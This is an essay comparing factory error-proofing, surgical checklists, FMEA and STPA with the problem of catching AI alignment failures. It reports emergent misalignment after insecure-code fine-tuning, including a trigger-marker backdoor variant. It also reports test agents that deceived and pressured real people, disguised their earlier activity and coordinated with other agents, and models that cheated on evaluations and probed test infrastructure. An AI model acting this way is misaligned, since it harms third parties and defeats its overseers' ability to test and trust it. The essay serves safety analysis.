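# Why error-proofing from aviation and manufacturing breaks down for AI alignment failures

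## How error-proofing works and what it depends on

Error-proofing is the practice of arranging work so that a particular mistake either cannot happen or is obvious as soon as it does. For example, some plugs fit their sockets only one way round. Japanese factories developed the practice in the 1960s under the name poka-yoke. Pilots and surgeons use a related tool, the checklist, which is a fixed list of items that someone confirms one by one before the work continues. People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) safety have since proposed similar tools for their own field, where the worry is that an AI model may pursue aims nobody meant it to have. How much such tools can help there depends on why they work in factories.

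### Springs in a dish

*Applying Mistake-Proofing to Software* (Robinson, 1997) recounts the standard example of error-proofing. In 1961, Shigeo Shingo, an industrial engineer who helped shape Toyota's production methods, visited a Yamada Electric plant that made a small switch with two push-buttons, each resting on a spring. Workers occasionally left out a spring. If nobody noticed in time, the company had to send an engineer to the customer to take the switch apart, insert the spring and reassemble it. Managers told the workers to pay more attention, but the fault kept coming back even though everyone meant well.

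Before Shingo changed the procedure, a worker took two springs from a large parts box and built the switch. The box looked the same whether the worker had taken one spring or two, so the worker had only memory to rely on. Shingo had the worker first put two springs in a small dish and then build the switch. A spring left in the dish at the end meant that one was missing from the switch. According to Robinson, the missing springs stopped altogether, and although the extra step slowed each assembly a little, the plant made up the time by avoiding repairs.

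Lean Blog's *Poka-Yoke and Shigeo Shingo* (2024) reprints a passage in which Shingo complains of supervisors who warn workers to be careful "as if they possessed divine infallibility". He recommends building a checklist, a word he treats as a synonym for poka-yoke, into the operation instead. Shingo first called the method baka-yoke, "foolproofing". Around 1963 the firm Arakawa Auto Body fitted a device to stop workers from welding seat parts on backwards. When a department head explained it to a part-time employee, she burst into tears, asked whether she had really been such a fool, and stayed home the next day. Shingo then switched to poka, an inadvertent mistake of the kind anyone can make. The new word was kinder, and it also describes the errors the method is for, which are slips by people who are trying to do the job properly.

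Shingo grouped the devices by how they detect a slip. Contact devices use shape or touch. For example, a steel pin on a fixture keeps a part from being seated the wrong way round. Fixed-value devices use a count. If a job takes six bolts and the bolts come in boxes of six, a bolt left in the box shows that one was missed. The springs in the dish work the same way. Motion-step devices check that the worker follows a sequence. For example, sensors on the parts bins can set off an alarm when the worker moves on without reaching into one of them.

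Error-proofing in any of these groups can either prevent a mistake or only signal it. Robinson's example of prevention is the old 3.5-inch computer diskette, which is slightly asymmetrical and will not go into the drive the wrong way. The dish only signals a mistake, because a worker can ignore the leftover spring. Prevention is often better, but it can be inconvenient. Some cars once would not start until the passengers had buckled up, but this was too intrusive, so manufacturers switched to a warning beep.

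Baudin (2014), in *Using Poka-Yoke Techniques for Early Defect Detection*, does not accept the dish as error-proofing, because it adds a handling step and physically prevents nothing. Baudin expects that a newcomer, or someone filling in for a sick colleague, will probably skip it to keep up the pace, and would rather hang a whisker over the assembly line that only a switch of the right height can touch. Baudin's definition of error-proofing is stricter than Shingo's, since Shingo's book presents the dish as a poka-yoke. But it rests on a serious practical concern. Baudin thinks people are certain to bypass any device that adds labour as soon as there is an emergency.

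A forcing function, a term engineers borrowed from the psychologist Donald Norman, is a design that blocks the next step until someone has done the required one. Grout and Downs's *A Brief Tutorial* describes an example from General Motors, where a machine welded nuts to the underside of a sheet-metal panel, out of the operator's sight. When the feed jammed, the machine ran its cycle anyway, and sometimes nobody noticed the missing nut until someone tried to bolt a part onto a car that was already welded together. Engineers drilled a hole through the electrode that holds the nut and ran an insulated wire through it, so that only a nut could close the circuit. Without a nut, no current flowed and the machine stayed idle. This kind of link, which lets a machine proceed only when a condition is met, is called an interlock.

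The General Motors wire also illustrates Shingo's view of inspection. He wanted factories to check the conditions for good work before each operation, which he called source inspection. Where that was not yet possible, he accepted checking the result right after the operation. He advised against sorting good products from bad at the end of the line, because it leaves the cause of the defects in place. One of Baudin's readers, who had discussed this with Shingo in 1989, recalls an assembly line for inlet manifolds in Japan where the hosts challenged visitors to produce a defective part and nobody could.

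### Checklists in cockpits and operating theatres

Many tasks consist of small steps, most of them invisible once done, and the usual tool for these is a checklist. Aviation adopted checklists in the 1930s, a date that medical papers such as *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* still cite when explaining their own. The practice is usually traced to a crash in October 1935, when Boeing's Model 299, the prototype of the B-17 bomber, went down just after take-off on a test flight for the US Army at Wright Field in Ohio. The crew had left on the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still while an aircraft is parked in the wind. Two of the men on board died. The aircraft had no mechanical defect and the crew were competent, but they had more to remember than on earlier aircraft. Army pilots responded by writing short lists of what to confirm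 at each stage of a flight.

A checklist like this is weaker than an interlock. A mechanical link that held the throttles closed while the gust lock was on would have made that take-off impossible, whereas a checklist makes forgetting the lock less likely, and only if someone reads it and looks at the lever. How much less likely is hard to estimate for aviation, but the data are better for surgery.

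Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a 19-item checklist based on World Health Organization guidelines. The surgical team goes through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, ask about allergies, check that any antibiotics were given within the past hour, and count needles and sponges. They also introduce themselves by name and role. Eight hospitals, from Toronto and London to Ifakara in Tanzania, recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients, introduced the checklist over a week to a month, and then recorded outcomes for 3,955 more. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

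Those effects are very large for a one-page checklist. The study compared results before and after hospitals introduced it, and did not assign operating rooms at random because staff would have carried the habit from one room to the next. Haynes and colleagues kept the study under a year to limit the influence of slow trends, and they said they did not know the mechanism. Results from individual hospitals show why it is hard to identify. At one, the share of patients who got their antibiotics on time rose from about 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, as one would expect if the checklist caught a step that staff had been missing. At another, staff carried out all six of the safety steps that the researchers tracked for 94% of patients both before and after the change, yet complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The briefings and introductions may have helped. The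 drop may also have been partly due to chance or the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to work better when they know that someone is watching, although the presence of an observer in the room did not account for it.

Five years later, *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) reported a much larger test. Ontario's health ministry had required hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a surgical checklist, and the study used this policy as a natural experiment. At 101 hospitals, it compared three months of surgery before the checklist was introduced (109,341 procedures) with three months after (106,370 procedures). After adjustment for the mix of patients, deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The uncertainty range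 for deaths runs from a fall of about 20% in the odds to a rise of 3%, which rules out a halving but leaves a modest benefit possible.

Critics blamed the way Ontario had introduced the checklist. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* describes an editorial by the surgeon and safety expert Lucian Leape, who thought it likely that the checklist "was not actually used". Nearly all the large community hospitals had reported compliance of 99% or 100%. Yet an observational study in the United Kingdom had found compliance of 55% for the part before surgery and 9% for the part after it, and a Dutch study had found complete checklists for only 39% of operations. Other critics suspected that Ontario's teams had adopted the checklist grudgingly, or that three months was too short to show results. The province also had not required formal team training.

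In a reply, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, wrote that few critics had considered that the early studies might have overestimated the checklist's benefit. All the items on the list together could not halve deaths, and some, such as monitoring the patient's oxygen, had been standard in North American hospitals for decades. Teams also tend to skip the list in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die, so any study that looks only at patients with a completed list will overstate the list's benefit.

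Later research has not settled whether surgical checklists reduce harm. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviewed 25 studies and found that improvements were inconsistent. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* includes a Scottish study of millions of hospital admissions, in which the checklist was associated with a 36.6% relative fall in deaths around surgery, with no matching improvement among non-surgical patients. That comparison group makes the study stronger than a simple before-and-after study, but Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a wider safety programme, and nobody can cleanly separate their effects. The safest reading is that a checklist helps when people had been missing an important step and the list gets them to do it. Completed forms are poor evidence of either condition.

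### The proposal to do the same for AI

The AI models discussed here are mostly language models, which consist of billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents. Its developers then train it on examples of the behaviour they want and on tasks where a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores each answer, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to favour answers that scored well. Developers don't write the resulting behaviour line by line, as a programmer would, so they learn how the model behaves largely by testing it. In these behavioural checks, they give the model questions, tasks and staged situations and judge its answers and actions. If the results satisfy them, they release the model for real work (deployment) and keep monitoring it. An alignment failure occurs when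 a model pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. If a model writes a faulty program because the task is too hard for it, that is an ordinary error, but rewriting the tests so that the faulty program appears to pass is an alignment failure.

Several groups have tried to apply older safety tools to AI. The most systematic attempt is *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people on a wide range of mental tasks.) Koessler and Schuett reviewed more than a hundred techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories and picked ten for AI companies to use against catastrophic risks. They included checklists but gave them the lowest of three grades, "encouraged", below "recommended" and "strongly recommended". A European Union expert group had already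 produced a checklist for trustworthy AI in 2020, Microsoft had one for responsible AI, and Hendrycks and Mazeika had suggested one in 2022 for judging whether a planned research project would raise or lower the risk of human extinction. Other researchers had adapted failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers write down each way a part can fail and what would follow.

Koessler and Schuett have fairly modest hopes for checklists. A company can write a list once and use it many times. Every employee can then help judge risks, for instance when choosing a research project, deciding how to train a model or deciding whether to publish, and the habit may spread a general concern for safety. They also expect some employees to find the lists a burden and fill them in superficially, as Leape thinks happened in Ontario, and they warn that checklists tend to miss risks nobody has thought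 of yet.

Error-proofing is also attractive as protection against haste. Koessler and Schuett count competition among the important sources of catastrophic risk, since it can lead companies to cut corners on safety. With a checklist, someone can work out in a quiet week what matters, and the team under deadline only has to confirm it. But Baudin's objection to the dish applies here too, because a list adds labour, and a team in a hurry is the most likely to skip it or tick the boxes without checking. Interlocks should hold up better. In one worked example, Koessler and Schuett consider a model that copies itself during or just after training, and the safeguards they mention include cutting the machines off from outside networks and requiring several people to authorise access. The second safeguard is effectively a forcing function.

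Two of their judgements bear directly on alignment. First, they left out techniques for keeping people reliable at routine tasks, the closest they considered to Shingo's devices, because AI companies did not at the time seem to have routine tasks in which an employee's mistake could lead to catastrophe. They would reconsider if, say, employees came to oversee a dangerous system. Second, they write that system-theoretic process analysis, an elaborate method for examining the safeguards around an inherently dangerous system, is probably more useful for controlling AI systems than for aligning them. The comparison with a factory is harder to make for alignment, which concerns a model's goals, than for control, which concerns what the model can do and who can stop it.

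### What the dish takes for granted

The dish at Yamada Electric worked because four things were true at that bench, so obviously true that nobody had to mention them.

The company designed the dish to prevent one omission, which it knew about from paying for repeated house calls. The dish doesn't prevent other mistakes. Robinson points out that a worker who takes both springs out of the dish and then drops one on the floor without noticing will see an empty dish and pass on a bad switch. Engineers call a particular way that something can go wrong a failure mode. Except by luck, an error-proofing device covers only the failure modes its designer had in mind. This is a problem for AI models because many of their failure modes have not yet been identified.

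Error-proofing depends on a reference that separates right from wrong. A correct switch has two springs, which anyone can check by counting. At Hewlett-Packard, Robinson's team had to check software menus in English and in 11 foreign versions, in languages the testers could not read. They wrote short scripts to enforce a handful of formal rules, for example that the shortcut letter for a menu item must occur in the item's name, and found 311 mistakes in 1,200 menus. They had no rule for whether "Fermer" was a good translation of "Close", so they left that to people who knew French. Judging much of what developers want from a model's conduct is more like judging a translation than checking a shortcut letter.

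Putting Shingo's springs in a dish as a check did not change the springs, but people do react to checks. They ignore warnings, tick boxes for steps they skipped, or work more carefully while someone watches. Shingo could mostly disregard this because the workers wanted to assemble the switch correctly and using the dish took almost no effort. If Leape is right, Ontario's hospitals passed the ministry's check without doing the work it was meant to verify. With an AI model, the thing being inspected can itself respond to the inspection, and some models can recognise when they are being tested.

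Finally, error-proofing depends on a pass predicting performance in use. At Yamada, an empty dish meant that two springs were in the switch, and they would still be there a year later in the customer's house because leaving the factory doesn't remove them. Grout's work with Stewart makes a stable process one of the requirements for fitting a device at all. Even at Yamada the prediction was narrow, since, as Robinson notes, an empty dish is no evidence that the springs are the right height or material. Similarly, the Hewlett-Packard scripts could pass a menu that failed to work when someone opened it. In surgery, a pass can predict well for the wrong reason. Urbach and colleagues discuss a Dutch hospital where the odds of death fell only among patients whose checklist was complete. They suspect that much of the difference came from which patients got a complete checklist, since teams tend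 to skip it for those in most danger. AI developers have a difficulty that Shingo never faced, because they can keep training a model until it passes, and by then a pass may no longer predict performance in use as it did at the start.

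## Failures that nobody has listed yet

Like Shingo's dish, many checklist items began with a failure that had already happened. Investigators work out which step would have prevented it, and that step goes on the list, as the gust lock did after the Model 299 crashed. People in aviation say that "checklists are written in blood". *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase to make the point that people often put a precaution into practice only after a disaster.

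### Listing failures in advance

Engineers also try to list failures before they happen. The usual method is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which the US military introduced in the late 1940s and carmakers later adopted widely. A team breaks a product or process down into parts or steps and writes down what each one is supposed to do. The team then asks how each one could fail to do that and enters every answer as a row in a table, along with the failure's effects, its possible causes, and the existing checks that might catch it.

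In the classic version, the team then gives each row three scores from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect would be, and occurrence is how often the cause is likely to arise. Detection runs the other way from what one might expect, with 10 meaning that the existing checks would almost certainly miss the problem. Multiplying the three gives a number between 1 and 1,000, and the team starts work on the rows with the highest numbers. Here is how Yamada's missing spring might look, with invented scores:

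| | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Existing check | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the dish | Spring left out | Switch fails at the customer's | Worker forgets | Worker's memory | 7 | 4 | 8 | 224 |
| With the dish | Spring left out | Switch fails at the customer's | Worker forgets | Spring left in dish | 7 | 4 | 2 | 56 |

The dish helps only because the worker notices the leftover spring. In this example, workers still forget springs as often as before, and the severity is unchanged because a switch without its spring is just as useless.

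Multiplying the scores is convenient but hard to justify, because they are rankings, and a severity of 8 is not twice as bad as a 4. It can also put the rows in the wrong order. Suppose a brake fault that could kill someone scores 10 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 3 for detection, while an annoying rattle scores 3, 7 and 7. The products are 120 and 147, so the rattle comes first. In 2019 the American and German car industry associations, AIAG and VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the product with a lookup table called action priority. The table sorts each combination of scores into high, medium or low priority, giving most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection, which puts the brake fault ahead of the rattle. For a high-priority row, the team has to improve the design or the checks, or write down why the existing ones are good enough.

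A failure that nobody has thought of has no row to score, so neither the product nor the lookup table helps with it. This is a problem in any industry, but it is worse for AI. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that FMEA suits hardware, where engineers know what each part is for and have records of how often it breaks down at random. A design error in software instead causes a failure whenever the right conditions come up, until someone changes the design. FMEA also examines parts individually and can miss failures that arise from how they interact. Khlaaf proposes that AI developers first state the conditions in which a system is supposed to work, as makers of self-driving cars do. That would make the list of possible failures more manageable, but companies sell general-purpose models for almost any work, and Khlaaf thinks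 the number of uses has made assessing their risks intractable.

### Estimating what is still unseen

Testers cannot list the failures they don't know about, but they can estimate how often such failures will occur. The statistician I. J. Good published the standard method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. Suppose a tester sorts 40 recorded failures of a model into kinds, and 6 of those kinds appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is 6 divided by 40, so about 15% of further failures should be of a new kind. If the 40 failures came from 1,000 sessions, a new kind of failure should occur in about 0.6% of further sessions.

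This works because the 40th failure was of a new kind only if none of the other 39 was of the same kind. Of the 40 failures in the record, 34 share a kind with at least one other and 6 do not. If their order was random, the chance that one of those 6 came last was 6 in 40, and the chance that the 41st failure will be of a new kind should be about the same.

The algebra confirms this. Suppose kind *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of all failures. The chance of missing it *n* times in a row is (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ, so the expected share of failures belonging to unseen kinds is the sum of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ over all kinds. The estimate, which is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by *n*, averages the sum of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹. The two sums are nearly equal when *n* is large, and the estimate is slightly too high on average.

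*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) recommends the same fraction to software companies deciding whether to release a program. The paper calls it a conservative upper bound, but it is conservative only on average. In a simulated program with 20 equally common bugs, the estimate after 25 reports averaged 29.3%, against a true figure of 27.7%. However, it was at or above the truth in only 53% of runs.

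With only 40 failures, the 15% is also very rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates an error bound by McAllester and Ortiz that holds for any mix of kinds. For 40 failures, the estimate is within about 83 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence, which rules out almost nothing. Guaranteeing an error within 5 points would take more than 10,000 failures. Actual errors are usually much smaller than this worst case, but the estimate still changes a lot with a few more or fewer one-offs. Three would have given 7.5%, and nine would have given 22.5%.

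*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a rule for when to stop testing. A tester who re-estimates the chance of a new kind of failure after every session, and stops as soon as it looks low enough, will sometimes stop on a lucky streak. To avoid this, the method tracks the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets before each session that no new kind of failure will appear. The odds are set to be fair if the chance of a new kind is, say, 10%. As long as the true chance is above 10%, the gambler should lose money on average, so a large fortune is good evidence that the chance has fallen below 10%. This holds however often the tester checks.

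They tried the method on 5,001 real sessions in which AI agents (models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps) wrote code for people. Of these sessions, 1,033 looked like failures. A language model judged what had gone wrong in each, and the researchers grouped its descriptions into 538 kinds, so each kind had come up fewer than two times on average. In simulations that drew sessions at random from this collection, the chance that the next session would show a new kind of failure fell from about 15% to below 10%. Confirming this drop took about 3,000 sessions on average.

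That much testing gives only modest assurance, and it doesn't account for how much harm a failure would do. Li and colleagues point out that a very unlikely failure could do unlimited harm without showing up in any sample. The result also depends on how finely the tester sorts failures. If every failure counts as its own kind, the chance of finding a new kind never drops.

A new model can invalidate the estimate. The calculation assumes that future failures will come from the same mix as the recorded ones, but the six one-offs came from the old model. Retraining may remove some failures and introduce others, and the old record doesn't cover the new ones. Li and colleagues can correct for a change in the tasks people bring if the tester knows how the mix of tasks has changed. Nobody can make a similar correction for a model that hasn't been run yet. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas treat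 each estimate as valid only for the version of the software it came from. Ordinary software often changes by a few lines at a time, so much of the old record may still apply. Training can change numbers throughout a model, and even a short training run on a narrow subject can affect the model's behavior far outside that subject.

### What insecure code did to GPT-4o

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reports one such case. The researchers started with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already trained to be helpful and avoid harm. They then fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) on 6,000 examples of one narrow behaviour. In each example, a user asks for help with a program, and the assistant supplies code without saying that it has a security hole.

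The researchers then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned. For example, it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions. The model also gave misaligned answers to a wider set of questions, though at a lower rate. The researchers named this behaviour emergent misalignment.

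The control experiments make a bug in the training data an unlikely explanation. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), one of the follow-ups, notes that the effect did not arise when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but framed as educational. In the educational version, the user had asked for flawed code, so the assistant was not deceiving anyone. The model seems to have learned something more general than how to write bad code, perhaps to act like the kind of assistant that would give it to an unsuspecting user.

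The effect also appears with training data other than code and in models other than GPT-4o. The original experiments produced it in several models, most strongly in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. Later in 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues induced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. They found it even in a model with half a billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is tiny by current standards. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the misalignment.

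A sensible checklist for the original training run would have included a test for insecure code, since the examples taught the model to write it. A careful team might also have checked whether the model still refused harmful requests, and it mostly did. Nobody had a reason to ask it about ruling the world. In one variant, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular marker appeared in the user's message. Without the marker, the model behaved normally on the other questions too, so a tester who asked the right questions would still have found nothing unless they knew the marker. Developers can now add emergent misalignment to their checklists only because someone has already found it.

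### A security test that reached real people

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, ran into an unlisted failure in its own testing. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an AI agent tries to break into, for example to find a protected piece of data. In 10 of 122 runs, which covered seven models, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

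In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer. When someone objected in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that the attempts had harmed anyone.

The agents had not been told to deceive people, but their instructions did not rule out social engineering (manipulating people to get past security) or using the open internet for it. AISI writes that it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed instructions ruling these out. The omission is understandable, since someone who hires a security consultant to attack a practice network probably wouldn't think to add that the consultant must not trick strangers.

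The institute's settings contributed as well. It had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure what the models could do, and it had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. It had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live, and general security monitoring picked up the unusual traffic only afterwards. In a number of runs, a badly configured prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going outside the intended scope. This error doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents did similar things in some runs where they had everything they needed. Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, reports that AISI's longer technical report lists five possible contributing factors.

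Before this incident, AISI had never observed attempts at social engineering aimed at real people. The institute called the main Mythos 5 sequence the clearest example it had seen of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour by an agent towards a real person without specific instructions, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The agent may have believed for some of the time that the people were part of the exercise, a question AISI took up again when it replayed the incident in October.

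Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and disabled filters attacked real targets. At that level of generality, the failure was foreseeable, and "The agent may attack something outside the test" would have been a reasonable row in an FMEA table in 2025. People are more likely to think of a general row in advance, but it gives them less help in choosing a check. For example, a check for unusual network traffic would not necessarily catch an agent that writes polite messages under a false name.

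The incident also violates the Good–Turing estimate's assumption that one observation does not influence the next. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for using what it had left behind, and later agents found and used this material. Most of the 19 actions also belonged to a single line of activity, so counting them as 19 separate failures would make the record look much more informative than it is.

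### Starting from the losses

A safety engineer could reply that this argument applies only to lists built from past accidents. Hazard analysis can also start from the outcomes people want to avoid and work backwards, which doesn't require a past accident. The best-known method of this kind is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed with colleagues. It treats safety as a problem of control, because accidents can happen even when every part works as designed, if the parts interact dangerously.

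Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a typical AI company whose engineers use an AI coding agent on the company's own software. They assembled this composite company from AI developers' public documents and from regulations. They considered FMEA but set it aside, as Khlaaf had, because it focuses on individual parts.

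STPA has four steps. Analysts first name the losses that the people responsible would find unacceptable. Carlucci and colleagues list six, including the loss of human control over the company's code and infrastructure. From these losses, analysts work out hazards, which are system states that could lead to a loss under bad enough conditions. One of the paper's eight hazards is that the agent works faster than its overseers can notice a problem and step in. Analysts then reverse each hazard to get a safety constraint, which in this case is that overseers must be able to detect and stop any safety-relevant action in time.

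Next, the analysts draw a diagram of who controls what. In this case, a safety and security team and a software engineer can both give orders to the agent, and the agent changes the code. Downward arrows stand for orders, such as shutting the agent down, and upward arrows stand for feedback, such as logs. The analysts also consider what each controller believes about the thing it controls, since many accidents start with a mistaken belief.

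They then ask when each order would be unsafe. It might be dangerous to leave it out, or to give it at all. It might come too early, too late or in the wrong sequence, or stop too soon or go on too long. For example, an order to shut down the agent is unsafe if the safety team gives it after the agent has produced something harmful.

Finally, the analysts ask how each unsafe order could come about, and how a correct order could fail to take effect. For example, the safety team might spot the problem at once but have to wait for slow approval, or the warning might be stuck in a queue. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to help generate about 250 such scenarios and grouped them into 35 general types. In one type, an agent runs into a restriction and finds a way around it.

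None of this required a company to have already shut down an agent too late. The paper came out in June 2026, the month before the AISI incident, and two of its hazards fit what happened rather well. One is an agent with more permissions than its task requires. AISI's agents needed the internet to download tools, but they could use much more of it than that. The other is oversight that cannot keep up with the agent, and AISI's security staff learned of the activity only afterward. Someone who had applied these two hazards to the test could have restricted the connection without imagining an AI agent with a false identity. The comparison is generous, since the paper was about a company's code and not a security test, and matches are easy to find in hindsight. Still, it is good evidence that an analyst can guard against a failure without predicting its details.

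Foreseeing a hazard also doesn't help if nobody acts on it. Kroll and colleagues argue that many famous disasters were not freak accidents. Some people working on the space shuttle knew that its rubber seals could fail, but the organisation did not act on this before a seal failure destroyed the Challenger in 1986. AISI describes a similar failure on a smaller scale. It had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

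STPA has clearer limits for alignment. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses it partly because older methods work best for systems that do not learn or develop new abilities, but states that its framework does not attempt to address alignment. An STPA diagram shows the model as a box with arrows going in and out. An analyst can write that the agent might run commands beyond its task, and plan for that, without knowing whether, why or how often it would. Carlucci and colleagues do not rank their scenarios by likelihood or severity because the necessary data are not public, and they expect that other analysts would produce a different set.

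STPA would have helped somewhat with emergent misalignment. An analyst could have reasoned that fine-tuning may change a model in ways its existing safeguards don't cover, and required new tests after every training run. Carlucci and colleagues describe a similar danger when a company upgrades its agent but leaves the monitoring tuned to the old one. But someone would still have had to decide what to test. The link between training on insecure code and answers about enslaving humanity comes from how language models learn, so a diagram of who gives orders to whom would not show it. Betley and colleagues found it by asking the model questions unrelated to code.

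## No settled reference to check a model against

Once a failure has been listed, a tester still has to recognise it when it happens, which is often easy in a factory. For example, an inspector can check a drilled hole with a go/no-go gauge, a rod with a thin end that should fit into the hole and a thick end that should not. The inspector doesn't need to know what the hole is for, because an engineering drawing gives the right diameter and a toolmaker has ground the gauge to match. Nobody has such a drawing for how an AI model should behave, so testers have to use substitutes.

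### The oracle problem

Software testers ran into this difficulty long before language models. They call whatever tells them a program's correct output an oracle, and the lack of one is the oracle problem. Weyuker (1982), in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, pointed out that people write some programs because they don't know the answer. A tester can check a payroll program by working out a few salaries by hand, but can't check a simulation of the airflow over an unbuilt wing that way.

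Testers have some ways around this. They can compare the program with another that does the same job, although both may contain the same mistake. They can also use metamorphic testing, which checks whether a program's outputs relate to each other as they should. For example, the sine of *x* always equals the sine of π − *x*, so a program that gives different values for the two has a bug, and the tester can know this without knowing either sine. But a program that always returned zero would pass this test, so passing doesn't show that the answers are right.

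Some of an AI model's work has a settled reference. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, and a program either passes its tests or fails them. Alignment also depends on whether the model reached the result by acceptable means, and a passing test doesn't establish that if the model rewrote the test. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators often compare an AI system with the people or software it would replace, which nobody ever formally certified. The safety argument then becomes that the AI system is no worse than what it replaces. This is useful to know, but it reveals little about faults the old system shared or had no opportunity to show.

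### People, other models and written principles

The most obvious substitute is human judgement, where someone compares what the model did with their own sense of what is acceptable. People differ on this, even in simple cases. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that people OpenAI hired to rank a model's answers agreed with each other on which was better only about 73% of the time. Some of the disagreement was probably harmless taste, but an inspector would not keep a gauge that gave two users different readings on a quarter of the parts.

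The record of a long task can also be too long to read. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated hacking exercises at AISI. In 153 of 200 runs, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 hit its limit of a million tokens (word fragments), which is more text than *War and Peace*.

Testers therefore often ask another model to grade the record. This compares one model's conduct with another model's opinion, and someone then has to check the grader. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) asked GPT-4 which of two answers was better, then asked again with the order swapped. GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. Graders have improved a lot since then, but a strong grader can still share the weakness it is looking for. Järviniemi and colleagues used Anthropic's Opus 5 to classify every run, including runs of Opus 5 itself.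 Any blind spot it had about attacks on strangers might have affected its grading too.

A developer can instead write down principles and compare the model's behavior with them. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tried this in *Constitutional AI*, where a model judged which of two answers better fitted a principle from a short list. Anyone can read written principles and argue with them, but someone still has to interpret them, and they can be wrong.

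AISI's hacking exercises come with written rules about what the model may attack, and the badly configured prompt in some of the July runs got these rules wrong. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the prompt declared off limits the network the model needed for the intended solution. Mythos 5 tried to attack that network in 7 of the 10 runs with this mistake. A grader would record seven violations under the rules as written but might record none under the rules the designers intended, although it is troubling that the model ignored an explicit rule.

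The rules can also leave something out, as AISI's did in July. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether a stranger it had attacked was a real person, in a few answers it even treated the stranger's absence from the list of forbidden targets as evidence of a simulation.

### Counting cheats

AISI had to deal with most of these problems in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study it published on 21 July 2026, a few days before the incident in which its test agents attacked real people. The study defines cheating as an action that is outside the scope of the task or explicitly forbidden by the rules, and that the model takes to reach its goal by a shortcut the task was not meant to allow. The model does not have to intend to deceive anyone. This definition covers more than breaking a written rule, so a grader also has to decide what the task's author meant.

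The models had to find a flag, which is a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer system. They were supposed to hack, but only within limits. Common ways of cheating included looking up the solution online, attacking a system other than the target, and probing the testing software to see whether it would leak the answer. A configuration error made one exercise impossible to solve. The model working on it wrote code, ran it on an outside service and tried to break into AISI's testing infrastructure, which set off a security alert.

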